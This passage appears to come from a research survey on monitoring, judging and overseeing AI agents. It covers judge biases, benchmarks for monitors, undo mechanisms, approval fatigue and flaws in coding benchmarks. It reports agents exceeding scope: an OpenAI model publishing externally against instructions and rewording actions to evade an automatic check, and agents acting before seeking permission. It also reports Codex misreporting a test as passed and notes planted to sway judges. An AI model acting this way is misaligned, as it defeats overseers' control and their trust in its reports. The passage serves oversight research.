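Wang and colleagues asked for finer judgments by having their judge answer, for every step, the same four questions that OSWorld-Pro's annotators had answered. To measure how well a person could do this, they had a second person label the same runs independently. The scores below are F1 scores, averaged over the "yes" and "no" answers.

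| Question about each step | Second person | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal was the agent working on? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Was that subgoal possible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Did the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Did the step complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was nearly as good as a person at recognizing finished work but much worse at recognizing impossible work. People marked subgoals as impossible in 15.3% of cases, while the model did so in only 5.1%. More reasoning made this worse, since the model marked 9.7% as impossible with reasoning turned off. Wang and colleagues note that this judgment is partly subjective, because a missing menu option might be in a submenu that nobody has opened. Still, a judge that assumes every task is possible could blame an agent for a failure it could not have prevented, such as a refund that the payment system rejected.

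A run can also be too large for a model to accept in one request. Wang and colleagues sent each run to the judge this way, and a request could contain hundreds of screenshots and 500 megabytes of data. Of the models they tried, only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted requests this large, and the others returned errors. A developer may therefore have to leave out some of the evidence for runs like these.

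### Choices that the user never saw

A run can pass its tests and still contain a decision that the user would have wanted to know about. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, present AgentMonBench, which tests whether a monitor can find such decisions in software work. It has three sets of 100 examples:

- For SpecGAP, the researchers deleted four or five requirements from a task's description and left the finished code unchanged. The monitor has to notice that the code makes choices the description no longer covers.
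- For SilentSwap, they left the description unchanged and altered five behaviors in the code. The monitor has to find where the code departs from the description.
- For FeedbackTrace, they took real sessions in which a user had objected to something a coding agent did, and cut each session just before the objection. The monitor has to identify the decision that the user was about to dispute.

One of the silent substitutions is in a program that scores answers. According to the description, an answer is correct only if it exactly matches the reference answer, but the altered code accepts any answer with a similar meaning. If the reference is "Paris" and the answer is "the French capital", the original program would give no credit and the altered one might give full credit. Every accuracy figure from the altered program would then measure similarity of meaning instead of exact matches.

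The researchers confirmed that the project's existing tests passed before and after the substitution, so an outcome check based on those tests would not detect it. They then wrote a new test for the affected behavior, which had to pass on the original code and fail on the altered code. Since each example contains five substitutions, the new test also had to pass with only the other four in place and fail with all five. This showed that a test could detect each substitution and that the other four did not cause the failure.

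The monitor receives the description and the altered code, but not the original code or the new tests. It must name the file, function and lines responsible, and say what the code should do and what it does instead. It is also told to report exactly five changes, which makes the task easier than real review, where nobody knows whether there is anything to find.

Sun and colleagues tried to help monitors by organizing the evidence first. An ordinary program builds their Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph without using a language model. The program cuts the code into small pieces and links each piece to its source. It groups pieces that belong to one activity by role: the condition under which something happens, the operation, and the result. For a transcript, the roles are what the user asked for, what the agent did, and how it responded. The program then groups related activities and links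 the groups where the evidence shows a connection, such as one function calling another.

For code, the monitor uses the description to choose files, and the program displays the parts that match the description, along with anything directly linked to them. In the scoring example, this could put the sentence about exact matches beside the function that compares meanings, but the monitor would still have to detect the conflict between them.

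The table gives results for four of the eight models tested, first with the original material and then with the graph. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Monitor | Missing requirements found (SpecGAP) | Altered code located (SilentSwap) | Disputed decision identified (FeedbackTrace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.456 → 0.505 | 0.464 → 0.671 | 0.480 → 0.493 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.328 → 0.331 | 0.294 → 0.425 | 0.378 → 0.480 |
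| Kimi K3 | 0.494 → 0.558 | 0.555 → 0.681 | 0.420 → 0.505 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.481 → 0.526 | 0.560 → 0.708 | 0.443 → 0.518 |

The graph helped all eight models locate altered code, but it helped them less in understanding the changes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.598 for describing what had changed, both with and without the graph. The researchers analyzed the failures of three models. About 70% to 80% of the failures on the two code sets, and all of those on FeedbackTrace, happened even though the monitor had the relevant code in view, so better search won't fix most of them.

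The same three models also did worse on longer records. Their chance of citing at least one correct piece of evidence in FeedbackTrace fell from 67% in the shortest third of the sessions to 42% in the longest third, and using the graph raised that 42% only to 53%. Even the longest sessions were a tiny fraction of the length of the 13-million-token run. However, all eight models ran with reasoning turned off or set to low, so these scores probably underestimate what a monitor could do with more reasoning.

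Every example in the main test contains something to find, so Sun and colleagues ran a separate test of false alarms, in which half the examples needed no warning. On SilentSwap, GLM-5.3 with the graph flagged 76% of the altered projects and 12% of the unaltered ones. Without the graph, it flagged 72% and 24%. On FeedbackTrace, GPT-5.6 Luna with the graph flagged 94% of the sessions that deserved a warning and 84% of those that didn't, so its warnings would hardly reduce the number a person had to read.

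### Real bugs that code-review agents miss

AgentMonBench's substitutions are artificial. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested review agents on bugs from the history of real projects. In a "lights-off" factory, AI would both write and review the code, with little or no human supervision.

The CRBugBench benchmark has 1,000 tasks from open-source projects and 800 from the private code of one large company. Human reviewers caught some of the bugs before the change became part of the project. Others got past the reviewers and were fixed later. In each task, the agent receives the project and the change that introduced the bug, but isn't told that there is a bug. It lists the problems it finds in order of severity. Three judge models from different companies then vote on whether any item on the list describes the known bug.

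The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its first five comments in 71.9% of the open-source tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so in 47.7%. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. It also found 64.2% of the bugs they had missed, which strongly supports automated review.

The agents' performance fell by up to 25.5% on the company's private code. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to bugs that a reviewer can't recognize from the changed lines alone. The private code also can't have been in the models' training data, whereas the open-source projects might have been.

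The analysis gives several reasons for the misses. Agents had more trouble with large changes that mixed different kinds of work, and with bugs whose cause and effect were in different parts of the project. Some believed a misleading comment or description written by the programmer. Others overlooked how an outside library behaved. The agents also seldom tested their suspicions. Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its turns and spent most of the rest reading and searching.

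Agents performed up to 5.8% better when their instructions encouraged them to explore the project more thoroughly, and this cost only 10% more. Using several agents together improved performance by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much.

The benchmark measures only whether the agent found the known bug. An agent that names the bug in one comment and wastes a programmer's time with four others would get the same score as an agent that only names the bug.

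### Labels that don't match what happened

Many monitoring systems use simple detectors, rather than language models, to search a transcript for a pattern and attach a label such as "verified its work". In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) checked whether such labels describe what the agent did.

In one study, eight models worked on school math problems with a calculator that returned a wrong number 15% of the time. One detector counted a result as checked if the agent entered the same calculation again. In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. Claude Opus 4.8 carried on with 6, without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error, and got the right answer. The detector recorded that the agent hadn't verified anything, although it had evidently noticed the error or recalculated the number itself.

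The detector could also mistake a loop for verification, since an agent stuck in a loop repeats its calculations too. When people reviewed the same runs, their agreement with the verification labels had a kappa of only 0.29, making these the least reliable of the labels they examined.

Other errors had nothing to do with the agents' conduct. In the researchers' chemistry tasks, Llama 3.1 left out the required answer line in 25 of 840 runs, and 17 of those runs stated the correct value elsewhere. In a small pilot study, another model failed to finish 10 of its 30 runs because it reached the step limit. A summary that counted all 10 as wrong answers would not show that the model had run out of steps.

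A judge model might have detected that the agent had silently corrected the calculator, but it could make the same kind of mistake if its rubric tested whether the agent "re-ran the calculation". Adeniji and colleagues recommend storing each label with its evidence, any human correction, and a note of whether the question applied to that run and whether the run was cut short. A reviewer at the shop who saw the label "identity not confirmed" could then go straight to the relevant step.

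### Known biases

Judge models have biases that have little to do with quality. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) lists three that earlier studies found: a bias toward whichever answer comes first, toward longer answers, and toward answers from the judge's own family of models. A monitor that grades one run at a time avoids the first bias because it doesn't compare answers. A long final report or a transcript full of impressive but unnecessary steps may still influence its grade.

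One way to test a judge for length bias is to make an answer worse by making it longer. KC added repeated sentences to good answers and asked a small Qwen model which version was better. The model chose the padded version 7.5% of the time in English and 25% of the time in Hindi. These figures are rough because there were only ten original answers per language. A developer could test any judge this way by padding transcripts with redundant steps.

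Larger models have the problem too. In one of Subramanian's tests, GPT-5.6 without reasoning was 11.3 percentage points less accurate when the more elaborate answer was the worse one than when it was the better one. The instructions warned every judge against rewarding length, formatting or a confident tone, so a warning evidently doesn't remove the bias. Subramanian's published comparison doesn't isolate the effect of confident wording on agent runs, but some judges accepted an agent's mistaken reasoning, which suggests that the wording matters.

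The transcript can also contain text addressed to the judge. Subramanian inserted a note to the evaluator into wrong answers and counted how often the note reversed a correct verdict. This happened in 0.4% to 2.3% of cases with the four large judges, but in 77.3% with a small Qwen model. A company that chooses a small judge to save money should first test whether such notes change its verdicts.

Lù and colleagues' results offer a limited check on whether judges favor agents built on their own model. Their GPT-4o judge overestimated the GPT-4o agent's success rate by 4.0 percentage points, Claude's by 5.0 and Qwen's by 9.4. A judge that favored its own model should have overestimated the GPT-4o agent more than the others, and this one didn't. The results cover only one old judge and four agents, so they don't rule out the bias elsewhere.

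### Whether judge and agent share blind spots

A more basic objection is that a judge may miss a mistake for the same reason the agent made it. In one of Lù and colleagues' examples, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one. The judge, which had no screenshot, agreed. If the agent and the judge are the same model, or learned from similar data, a screenshot might not help, because both could misread the layout.

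The usual response to a judge's mistakes is to use several different judges. Suppose each of three judges misses 20% of bad runs, and a run is flagged only if at least two of them object. If their misses are independent, the vote misses 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10%, of bad runs. If all three miss the same runs, it still misses 20%. The benefit therefore depends on how different the judges' mistakes are, which a developer can learn only by comparing the judges' verdicts with expert labels.

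The three judges that Yang and colleagues used agreed with one another almost perfectly. More importantly, their majority vote agreed closely with people on a sample of 40 reviews (kappa of 0.89). But the judges only had to match a comment to a known bug, which is much easier than finding the bug.

The other reply is to let the judge examine the end state and the original records. Sun and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's coding agent Codex on five research tasks based on real problems. They ran each task once normally and once with a review procedure that made Codex inspect its code, data and logs before reporting. In one task, Codex reported that a test of a live online service had passed. With the review, it found that the program had reused a stored response and never contacted the service. In all five tasks, the review revealed a problem that Codex hadn't reported to the user in time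 during the normal run.

These cases suggest that an agent sometimes misses a problem it could recognize because it hasn't inspected the evidence, since the same agent found the problem once it had to look. But five chosen cases with one run each can't show how often requiring inspection works. Other misses persist even when the judge has the evidence in full view, as they did in AgentMonBench, and those need a different judge or a person.

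Outside testers have found gaps in one AI laboratory's monitoring of its own agents, so a company's statement that it monitors every run needs checking too.

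## The case for not waiting until the end

Even a monitor that judges every finished run correctly can't unsend an email the agent sent halfway through. If the shop's agent refunds $40 to an impostor, a reviewer can find the missing identity check and the shop can change the agent's instructions, but the money may be gone. Salas (2026), in *Authority at Commit Time*, argues that later records can document an outside effect or help compensate for it but "cannot make the original effect unhappen".

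In Salas's proposed design, agents can only propose actions, and a separate service checks each proposal against current policy before carrying it out. In a test, requests that used their own credentials bypassed the service and caused eight outside effects. Comparing the two systems' records revealed all eight, but only after they had happened.

Ordinary mistakes also waste more work when they are caught late. An agent that picks the wrong dataset in its first hour may spend the next ten building on it, and correcting the choice then means throwing that work away.

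Few of an agent's actions seem to need judging in advance. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) found in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* that 0.3% of 355,942 coding-agent actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as recursive deletes. A company could therefore check only the irreversible actions beforehand, provided it can identify them.

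### What people can and cannot take back

An agent's edit to a private file is easy to reverse if someone saved a copy. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly: a full record of it exists, whoever is responsible already has the authority to restore it alone, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed version.

A sent email fails the last condition because the recipient has still read it, even if the sender keeps a perfect copy of the mailbox. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, from read-only to irreversible, and put deliberate disclosure to outsiders in the most serious class even if the sender can delete the stored message. A search may also disclose confidential data by sending it to another company in the request.

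An agent can act without permission even if its action can be undone. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a software release with the owner's approval, which the owner then withdraws. The software hasn't changed, so a system that checks only its version publishes it and reports success. The owner can take the release down, or even approve it the next day, but neither would mean that the agent had permission when it acted. Similarly, if a patient consents to the sharing of records after an agent has shared them, the agent still lacked permission at the time.

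Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, observed agents that took a forbidden action and then asked for permission as if they hadn't yet acted. If the approver agreed, the record would contain an approval, and only the timestamps would show that it came after the action. The paper also quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, who gave poor adherence to scope and authorization as one reason for shelving the model GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned release.

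Sorting actions in advance is harder than these examples suggest. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools, marking 62% as read-only and 21% as irreversible. When Sufi later rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions, only 75 ratings matched the draft and 67 were more severe. Some differences came from whether the rating took into account that an outsider might have seen the change.

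### GoEX: act first, validate afterwards

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) take the opposite position in *GoEX*. They argue that people find it hard to read code and predict what it will do, and much easier to judge the result, so the agent should act and a person should validate the outcome afterwards. They compare this to judging a cake by tasting it rather than by checking the recipe. They accept that checking the process might be preferable for an audit report.

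GoEX is their software for running an agent's actions this way. Its first safeguard is undo, which works differently for each kind of action:

- For requests to online services, GoEX looks up the opposite of the requested action in a table. If the table has no entry, a language model writes one, and GoEX records whether it worked. Developers who want a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions listed there.
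- For databases, the user chooses between two methods. A language model can write an operation that reverses the change, which GoEX tests on a small invented copy of the database. Or the database can hold the change as an unfinished transaction until the user accepts or cancels it.
- For files, the choice is between a reversal written by a model and Git, a program that stores earlier versions.

The other safeguard, damage confinement, is for actions that can't be undone. GoEX searches the user's request for the name of a service and unlocks only that service's credentials. A request to send a Slack message gives the agent access to Slack but not to the user's bank. GoEX also runs the agent's code in an isolated container, so the code can reach only what it needs.

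### Where undo and damage limits fail

Neither undo nor damage confinement solves the problem that opens the GoEX paper, in which a user asks an assistant to email the boss and it sends a sensitive email to the wrong person. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that a sent email can't be undone. Damage confinement can't help either, because the task requires permission to send email. Patil and colleagues suggest that a user could let the assistant read emails but not send them, which would prevent the mistake but also stop the assistant from doing the task.

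Matching service names is also crude. A request to email an accountant about a bank statement might unlock the bank account. Developers can substitute a better rule, but then someone has to maintain it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the same difficulty with sandboxes, which safely isolate an agent from the rest of a computer but need someone to configure each new capability.

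An undo written by a model may not work. Patil and colleagues acknowledge this and say their philosophy is to let the model be wrong at most once. Even one mistake could do unacceptable damage to the shop's order history.

Even an undo that works as designed can erase work that other people have done since the agent finished, and the longer a review takes, the more of that work there is to lose. Waghmare and Sufi restored saved copies of files that somebody else had edited after the agent, and the later edits disappeared. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added to it. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a check against that state would have found nothing wrong. Merging the file versions preserved the later work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but someone had to resolve overlapping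 edits.

GoEX's most dependable way to undo a change is to leave the transaction unfinished until the user has looked at the result. This works because the change isn't final before then, which makes it very close to approval in advance. Patil and colleagues also propose that online services offer dry runs, so that users could preview an agent's changes before accepting them.

Later systems have extended the undo half of the design. *POLAR* (2026) describes two of them. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step of a task and runs these in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS has a separate undo agent that keeps a list of everything done so far. Such systems are still unusual. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found any form of rollback in only 27, and a way to reverse outside effects such as payments in even fewer.

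Others focus on making clear what undo leaves behind. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a rollback screen that marks the effects it can't reverse, so that users don't mistake a partial undo for a complete one. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) measures only the loss that remains after the database's own undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that the share of a task's actions an agent can roll back depends on its tools. A developer can therefore work out that share before the run and decide where undo is an adequate safeguard.

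### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. OpenAI discovered this behavior after its staff began to use the model, because tests before the internal release hadn't revealed it.

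In one case, the model published its results on a public website although it was told to post them only to an internal channel. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but people had already read it, and six later record-setting entries in a public contest cited it. This did little obvious harm, but the same thing could have happened with confidential data.

In another case, an automatic check blocked one of the model's actions, and the model changed the action's form so that the check wouldn't recognize it. Each step could look acceptable even though the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI concluded that approving actions one at a time was no longer enough for such a model.

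The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to retain its instructions during long runs. It also added a monitor that checks the whole run as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user if it detects signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The user may let the work continue if the alarm was false.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and missed only ones of low severity. It gives no rate, and the model didn't necessarily try the same thing again in each replay. After this test, OpenAI restored limited internal access, and by July 20 it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks of use.

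The account is good evidence that tests before release can miss serious behavior. It is weaker evidence that the monitor works, because OpenAI designed the safeguards, chose the replays and judged the results.

### What each stage of a run reveals

A monitor that can pause a run has to decide with only part of the record. CatchBench, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, tests what automated methods can find before a run (when only the agent's configuration exists), during it, and after it. The "during" and "after" rows below use the same coding and customer-service runs. The baseline in the first row is flagging every permission, and in the other rows it is random guessing.

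| Stage | Question | Measure | Baseline | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Which permissions does the agent not need? | F1 | 0.601 | 0.695 |
| During | Will this coding run fail? | AUROC | 0.483 | 0.818 |
| During | Will this customer-service run fail? | AUROC | 0.498 | 0.645 |
| After | Did the coding run fail? | AUROC | 0.483 | 0.850 |
| After | Did the customer-service run fail? | AUROC | 0.498 | 0.665 |
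| After | Which step caused the failure? | Share correct | 11.9% | 45.2% |

The configuration can show that an agent has a refund tool it doesn't need, but not whether an agent that does need the tool will misuse it. Some of the scores also reflect how Zhao and colleagues assembled the data. In one of their six sources, the tool the agent needed always came first in the list, so a rule that flagged every tool after the first got a perfect score.

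Each "during" score is an average over four points in the run, from the first quarter to the end. The coding score probably overstates how well the methods work. Failed coding runs in this collection were shorter than successful ones, and the size of a run's first quarter reveals how long the whole run will be. A model that used only size scored 0.794 at that point. A real monitor couldn't do this, because it wouldn't know that it had reached the quarter mark.

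On customer-service runs, no method at any stage reached 0.70, the threshold Zhao and colleagues set for an early warning. Having the complete record barely helped. But these methods were statistical models of a run's size and structure, and a language model that read the conversation might do better.

Waiting for the full record makes it possible to look for the cause of a failure, but models still got it wrong about half the time. GPT-5.5 named the decisive step in 45.2% of 126 failed runs, and the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 managed 45% to 50%.

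But a program can sometimes step in without forecasting the whole run. To protect the refund, it only needs to know whether the agent has confirmed the customer's identity. Fayyazi and colleagues studied a harder version of this problem, in which a single fact somewhere in the task decides whether an action is allowed. They tried to predict violations from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

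The prediction was poor just after the agent had read the decisive fact, with an AUROC of 0.58. The AUROC was 0.94 immediately before the action, although a monitor that read the agent's written reasoning did at least as well at that point. So the best time to check an action may be just before the agent takes it.

Fayyazi and colleagues used the prediction to intervene before a flagged action runs. The first time the system flags an action, it adjusts the model's activations and has the model try again. It sends any later flagged action to an approver. In tests that restarted the model Gemma-4 just before a violation, this cut the violation rate from 70% to 9%, and the model still completed all its authorized work. The approver in these tests was a program that applied the correct permission rule, and a person would probably make more mistakes. The method also requires access to the model's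 activations, which most companies that rent a model don't have.

### Oversight strategies compared

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists previewing the plan, confirming risky steps, and pausing the agent or taking over among the most practical ways for a person to step in while an agent works. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of oversight strategy matters by having 48 people supervise agents in a live web environment under four strategies. The strategies differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and in how closely the person stayed involved.

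Agents took fewer problematic actions under strategies built around a plan, but those strategies had a less reliable effect on whether people stopped the problematic actions they could see. Participants' comments suggested that having the controls wasn't enough, and that people stepped in when they recognized that a moment needed their judgment.

This result favors stepping in before the run over watching during it. It also fits the finding by Dhanorkar and colleagues that developers try to prevent problems as well as react to them. A pause button protects users only if something alerts them at the right moment, as OpenAI's monitor is meant to do.

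### Interruptions, habit and lost autonomy

Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often a cautious approval rule would interrupt people. They replayed 1,209 ordinary recorded runs under a rule that required approval for any action that couldn't be exactly undone and any that might send out data the agent had read. The rule would have interrupted people 1,904 times, or for more than one tool call in five. A simpler rule that distinguished only reading from writing would have interrupted them 1,895 times, so the more careful classification did not reduce interruptions.

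In 29 recorded runs where an attacker had manipulated the agent, the careful rule would have triggered a question to the user about the harmful action every time, compared with 18 times for the simpler rule. It is not known how users would have answered. All 11 extra cases depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

Anthropic's figures suggest that users would often have approved an agent's actions if asked. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to carry out an action. They reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they evidently don't approve everything out of habit. A plan comes once and concerns what the user wants, while there can be hundreds of permission requests.

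Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action and blocks dangerous ones, stopped 89% of the same commands.

These results support Anthropic's decision to change its own product, and the testers weren't working on projects they cared about, so they may have been less careful than developers guarding their own code. The comparison is also incomplete, because the announcement doesn't give the share of harmless commands that auto mode blocked in the study. Still, a fall from 17% to 5% is hard to reconcile with the idea that more requests always mean more safety.

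*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this effect with a simulated reviewer who becomes less reliable after a certain number of requests. For a reviewer who could handle 25 requests, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the system referred every action, compared with 42% when it referred only 64% of actions. The model assumes that reviewers tire, so it can't prove that they do, but it shows how asking less often could be safer.

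Interruptions also remove much of the reason for using an agent. A run that stops for approval overnight makes no progress until someone responds. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, although teams that adopted it may already have differed from the others.

Automatic checks can avoid some of this loss. Santos-Grueiro tested agents on coding tasks in which the owner withdrew permission to publish to the live system. An ordinary publishing service carried out all 12 unauthorized releases that three leading models attempted. A service that rechecked permission at the moment of publication carried out none, and in 11 of 12 cases the agent then published to a test system its instructions named as the alternative. The check typically added less than a thousandth of a second.

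Such a check works only if someone has written down who may do what. The shop can have its payment system reject any refund without a confirmed identity, with no employee approval needed, but it can't write a similar rule for whether an apology to an angry customer has the right tone. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

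## Does passing the check mean the work is right?

The required end state is harder to specify for software than for a refund, and a project's maintainers reject some patches that pass every test. Frequent rejections would mean a developer can conclude less from a high score.

### Two kinds of wrong verdict

An outcome check can pass work that an expert would reject (a false pass) or fail work that an expert would accept (a false rejection). Suppose an agent submits 100 patches, and an expert who read all of them would accept 50.

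| | Expert would accept | Expert would reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the check | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| Failed the check | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The agent's success rate is 65% according to the check, but its true rate is 50%. The 20 false passes raise the measured rate by 20 points, and the 5 false rejections lower it by 5. With 20 false passes and 20 false rejections, the measured rate would equal the true rate, but the check would still be wrong about 40 patches.

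The check's errors also shrink the differences between agents' scores. This check passes 90% of good patches and 40% of bad ones, so an agent whose patches are good 80% of the time would score 0.9 × 80 + 0.4 × 20, or 80%. Its true rate is 30 points higher than the first agent's, but its score is only 15 points higher.

The ranking stays correct as long as the check makes each kind of error equally often for both agents. If a third agent had a true rate of 45% but 60% of its bad patches passed, it would score 73.5%, well above the first agent, although its work would be worse.

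### What maintainers would merge

METR, a research organization that measures what AI models can do, published a direct comparison of tests and experts in March 2026. The comparison used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks with hidden tests that people had screened for fairness.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 problems and decided whether they would merge each one into the project's main code. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

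The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches for the same benchmark. The projects had merged all of them years before, but the maintainers, who didn't know which patches were human-written, approved only 68%. METR uses this figure to measure how inconsistent reviews are and divides each model's merge rate by it. If the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%.

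After this adjustment, the merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated scores, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. All three projects showed a gap, with adjusted values ranging from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI-written patches as often as good human ones, and that they never approve a bad one. It is also based on only 47 patches, so from sampling error alone, the true baseline could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. Even at 54%, the gap would be about 15.5 points.

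The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't solve the problem or had bugs, it broke other code, or its code was of poor quality, such as being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. But The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of rejections to basic functional errors, so the tests had passed code that didn't work properly.

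The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more functional errors in its passing patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was well below the Claude models.

METR also tried a lower standard, in case the maintainers had rejected good work over minor problems. The maintainers had estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and they put about 85% of the human patches at least 80% of the way there. Counting every patch above that level as a success cut the unadjusted gap from 34.9 points to 23.8, which is still large.

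### One attempt without feedback

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing code that maintainers would merge. Each agent had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work in response to reviewers' comments before a project accepts it. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the quality problems.

How much this caveat matters depends on whether someone reviews the patch before merging it. A developer who reads each patch and returns the faulty ones will get more good work from an agent than these merge rates indicate, but a company that merges whatever passes the tests will also merge faulty patches.

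Other features of the study could bias its results in either direction. The maintainers worked without the automated tools they normally use and may have recognized some of the human patches. They also ignored missing tests, which made the review easier on the agents. The problems were small, and the human fixes changed about 17 lines on average.

The models are also more than a year old. METR converted its results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes to do it, at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments, although METR warns that these estimates are unstable.

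The Decoder reports that Joel Becker, one of the researchers, said AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even large gaps close quickly. At that pace, the maintainers' figure would reach 50 minutes in roughly 8 to 16 months. By then the automated figure would also have risen, so a test score could still overstate what the newest model can do. METR found weak evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best of their time.

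### Audits of the tests

METR's study is mainly about false passes, while OpenAI's audits found many false failures, where correct work fails the check. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, because its design was flawed and models had seen some of its problems during training. A correct patch from a model that remembers the fix doesn't show that the model could solve a new problem.

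OpenAI instead recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter first examined each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. In one of OpenAI's two reviews of those tasks, agents built on its coding tool Codex ran the tests and searched the project, partly to see whether a programmer could have worked out an unstated requirement from nearby code. A researcher made the final decision and counted 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

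In the other review, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task and formed their own opinions before seeing the automated analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

The faults fall into four main groups:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests demand a particular implementation that the instructions don't mention | False rejection |
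| Underspecified instructions | The instructions omit a requirement that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer | False rejection |
| Misleading instructions | The instructions point toward behavior that the tests reject | False rejection |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests cover only part of the requested feature | False pass |

Many of these faults arise because the tasks OpenAI audited came from the history of real projects. The programmers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, and often settled its details in a long discussion that the model never sees. A different fix that works equally well may therefore fail the tests.

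The two reviews disagreed most about low-coverage tests. These were the engineers' most common finding for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Even the higher figure may be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, and the filter may have missed some with low-coverage tests. Its evidence included records of failed attempts, which can expose a test that is too strict, but a bad patch that passes leaves no failure to investigate.

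Models can pass some broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved all the others and no broken ones would score 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 10% of the benchmark. It might have submitted incomplete work that weak tests accepted, guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original fix, but we can't tell which from the score alone.

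OpenAI and METR seem to disagree about how often tests reject correct work, but their findings may both be right. OpenAI mentions finding similar faults in SWE-bench Verified, while METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the benchmark's tests and found a valid patch for only 1 of the 27 problems involved. That result is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, and METR hadn't chosen the patches at random.

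### Criteria written by maintainers

Having maintainers write the check can narrow the gap. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, did this for its benchmark FrontierCode (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). More than 20 open-source maintainers each spent over 40 hours per task, setting the task and defining what they would accept.

Some of the criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse a patch that failed one. Others, such as readability, affect the score but wouldn't prevent a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that passes them all gets a weighted share of the points.

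Programs apply the criteria where they can. They run hidden tests, check that the patch changes no unrelated files, and run the agent's own tests on the original faulty code, where those tests must fail. A test that passes on the faulty code wouldn't have detected the problem. A language model can adapt the hidden tests to the patch's function names, so that a valid patch isn't rejected for using different ones. Language models also judge the style of the code.

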